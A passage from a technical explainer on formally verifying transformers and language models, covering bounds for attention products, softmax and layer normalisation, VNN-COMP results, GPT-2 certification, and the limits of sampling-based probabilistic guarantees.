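Transformers differ from the networks above in more than size. A transformer processes a sequence of vectors, one for each image patch or token (a word or part of a word). An attention layer computes three further vectors q, k and v from each of them and combines these across positions. Leaving out a scaling constant, it computes

```
score(i, j)  = q_i · k_j
weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / (sum over l of exp(score(i, l)))
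output(i)    = sum over j of weight(i, j) · v_j
```

The first and last lines each multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose x and y both lie between −1 and 1. At x = y = 0, the true product is 0, but the tightest linear limits on x·y allow any value from −1 to 1. The largest gap between the product and either limit is a quarter of the width of x's range times the width of y's range, so halving either range halves the gap.

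A ReLU becomes exactly linear once the solver fixes its state, but a product stays nonlinear on every smaller range, so linear bounds on it always leave some error. A transformer therefore has no finite list of activation patterns that would settle every query. α,β-CROWN can still use branch and bound by splitting the ranges of nonlinear functions other than ReLU, and the query may succeed when the remaining error is smaller than the margin.

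Tighter bounds on the products reduce the number of splits. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues propose two families of linear bounds with adjustable parameters for these products. Similarly, α-CROWN lets the solver choose the lower bounding line for a ReLU that works best for a particular query.

### Softmax

The second line of the attention calculation is the softmax function again, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. If two scores each lie between −1 and 1, each weight lies between about 0.12 and 0.88. Interval bounds treat the two weights as independent, so under these bounds their sum can be anywhere from 0.24 to 1.76. If both values v are 10, the output is exactly 10, but the intervals allow anything from 2.4 to 17.6.

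A solver can avoid this by tracking how the weights depend on each other. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) rewrites each weight in terms of differences between scores and expresses all the weights with the same symbols, so the shared part can cancel when the solver subtracts one weight from another. The paper claims that no earlier method handled softmax soundly for a whole set of inputs. This is doubtful, because PyRAT's developers describe sound support for softmax in their tool.

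Ordinary zonotopes are fast but describe softmax imprecisely. In *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025) use a more expressive kind that adds linear constraints and symbols with only two possible values. These zonotopes can represent sets with gaps or dents, but computing their bounds normally takes a MILP solver and exponential time. They instead use Lagrangian duality, which brings constraints into a bound through multipliers, as β-CROWN does with splits.

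### Normalisation

Normalisation rescales the values inside a network. Batch normalisation uses an average and a spread that stay fixed after training, so it is a linear operation that solvers can handle easily. Standard transformers instead use layer normalisation, which calculates both from the current input and then divides by the spread.

Layer normalisation divides by the spread of its input values, which can magnify tiny changes. With only two values a and b, it gives (1, −1) if a is larger and (−1, 1) if b is larger, however small the difference. Real networks add a small constant to the spread, which turns this jump into a very steep slope. Real layers also contain hundreds of values, so they rarely behave this badly, but a solver still needs a lower limit on the spread to get a useful bound.

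### The vision transformers in the competition

The two vision transformers in VNN-COMP avoid the last problem because their proposers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. Both are very small, with two or three layers and three attention heads (sets of attention weights) each. One divides the image into 4 patches and the other into 16. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 60%.

α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties at ε = 1/255, and PyRAT proved 70. ACT received credit for all 200, but nobody can check the extra answers. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN proved 127 of the 167 properties that it did not refute, or 76%, compared with 62% for the transformers. The ResNets have more than 30 times as many parameters. Both benchmarks leave out properties that are easy to prove, so attention probably makes verification harder here, though the two sets of images and networks differ in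 other ways too.

Attention also makes solver errors more likely. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, describe a fault in Marabou on this benchmark. Marabou passed the products and softmax operations to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, which could report that no solution existed where a counterexample was expected. The same fault may have caused Marabou's false UNSAT answers on the SoundnessBench transformers.

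### How far has verification of language models got?

Among the cases here, the largest language model with a published check of this kind is GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than VGG-16. TrainVerify checked the training plans of Llama 3, which is more than 3,000 times larger than GPT-2, without using the values of the weights.

The GPT-2 result comes from *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). The property is that the model's most likely next token stays the same throughout a small neighbourhood of one input. GPT-2 chooses from 50,257 tokens, so the leading token's score has to stay above 50,256 others, and tracking how all of these scores change takes too much computation. The method therefore has two parts:

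1. It uses a zonotope to compare the leading token directly with the other highest-scoring tokens, 20 in total.
2. For all the remaining tokens, it uses a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the scores can change as the input moves. A token that starts far behind can't catch up within a small neighbourhood.

The second part was weaker. In one setting, 25 of 50 samples passed the comparison with the highest-scoring tokens but got no certificate because the Lipschitz bound was too loose. The paper suggests calculating a tighter bound by following the change through all 12 layers. It also discusses calibrating a safety factor, so the method may estimate part of the bound instead of proving it. If so, the certificates are weaker than UNSAT answers from a sound verifier.

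The same paper checks BERT-tiny, a very small language model, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The tests used 100 samples of eight tokens each, which is shorter than most real reviews.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses CORA's zonotopes to verify language models and notes that verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete. NeuralSAT's developers list a 2026 paper on ZonoGPT, a set representation intended for large GPT models.

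Long inputs also make checking harder, because each attention head compares every position with every other, and the number of scores grows with the square of the input length. The 16 image patches of the larger vision transformer produce about 256 scores per head. In GPT-2, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, but a text of 1,000 tokens still produces about half a million scores in each of the 144 heads.

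### Choosing the input set for text

A small change in an image's brightness gives another valid image. Tokens are discrete and can't be changed slightly, so researchers have to decide which other texts count as similar. They commonly allow words to be replaced with synonyms. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) names such substitutions as a threat in its framework for formal fairness certificates. If each of ten words can be kept or replaced with one of four synonyms, the sentence has 5^10 versions, almost ten million.

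A solver can cover all of these versions with one box. Language models first turn each token into a vector called an embedding, and the box for each position must contain the embeddings of the word and its synonyms. But the box also contains vast numbers of vectors that don't belong to any word. The proof may fail because of one of these vectors, even if the property holds for every real sentence.

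Safe NLP has the same problem with whole sentences. Its queries test, for example, whether a classifier recognises different wordings of the question "are you a robot?", so that a chatbot can answer truthfully. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 662 of the 1,080 properties, but each is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence. The proofs don't cover every wording either, because a new one can fall outside the box. The solver verifies only the 128-ReLU classifier, not the language model that turns sentences into its input numbers.

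Even if these problems were solved, current properties would fall far short of what people want from a chatbot. "The next token stays the same near this prompt" is a precise condition on one output, but "the model never helps with a crime" covers an enormous set of prompts and long answers. Nobody has a formula for which of those answers count as helping.

### What probabilistic guarantees give up

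Sampling can support claims about networks too large for a proof. NNV and n2v both include a method based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses random samples to predict the range of future ones. In its simplest form, the method runs the network on n random inputs and records the largest output. If another input comes from the same distribution, the chance that its output is larger is at most 1/(n + 1), which is 0.1% for 999 samples.

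The method only has to run the network, so the amount of computation does not depend on the number of unstable ReLUs, and it works for attention and softmax as well as for ReLU. According to the NNV team's description, reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, the method scales better to large networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

These guarantees apply to a random input, whereas an UNSAT answer covers every input. On the two-ReLU network, about 0.25% of the input square gives an output of 1.99 or more. The chance that 200 random samples all miss this region is 61%. If they do, the method reports a largest output below 1.99, with at most a 0.5% chance that a new random input gives a larger one. That statement is correct, but the property "y stays below 1.99" is false, and an attack finds a counterexample within a few steps.

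The gap is much larger when someone is deliberately looking for a failure. If a SoundnessBench network has a planted counterexample in a tiny region, a probabilistic guarantee could be correct and still offer no protection against an attacker who knows where to look.

For random faults, such as sensor noise, a probabilistic guarantee can be what a user needs if the samples follow the same distribution as the real inputs. This is easier to ensure for a sensor than for a chatbot, whose users can change how they write prompts at any time. The guarantee also has to include its distribution and error probability. The VNN-COMP results list UNSAT answers only as "verified", so they don't show which of those from NNV and n2v, if any, come from sampling.
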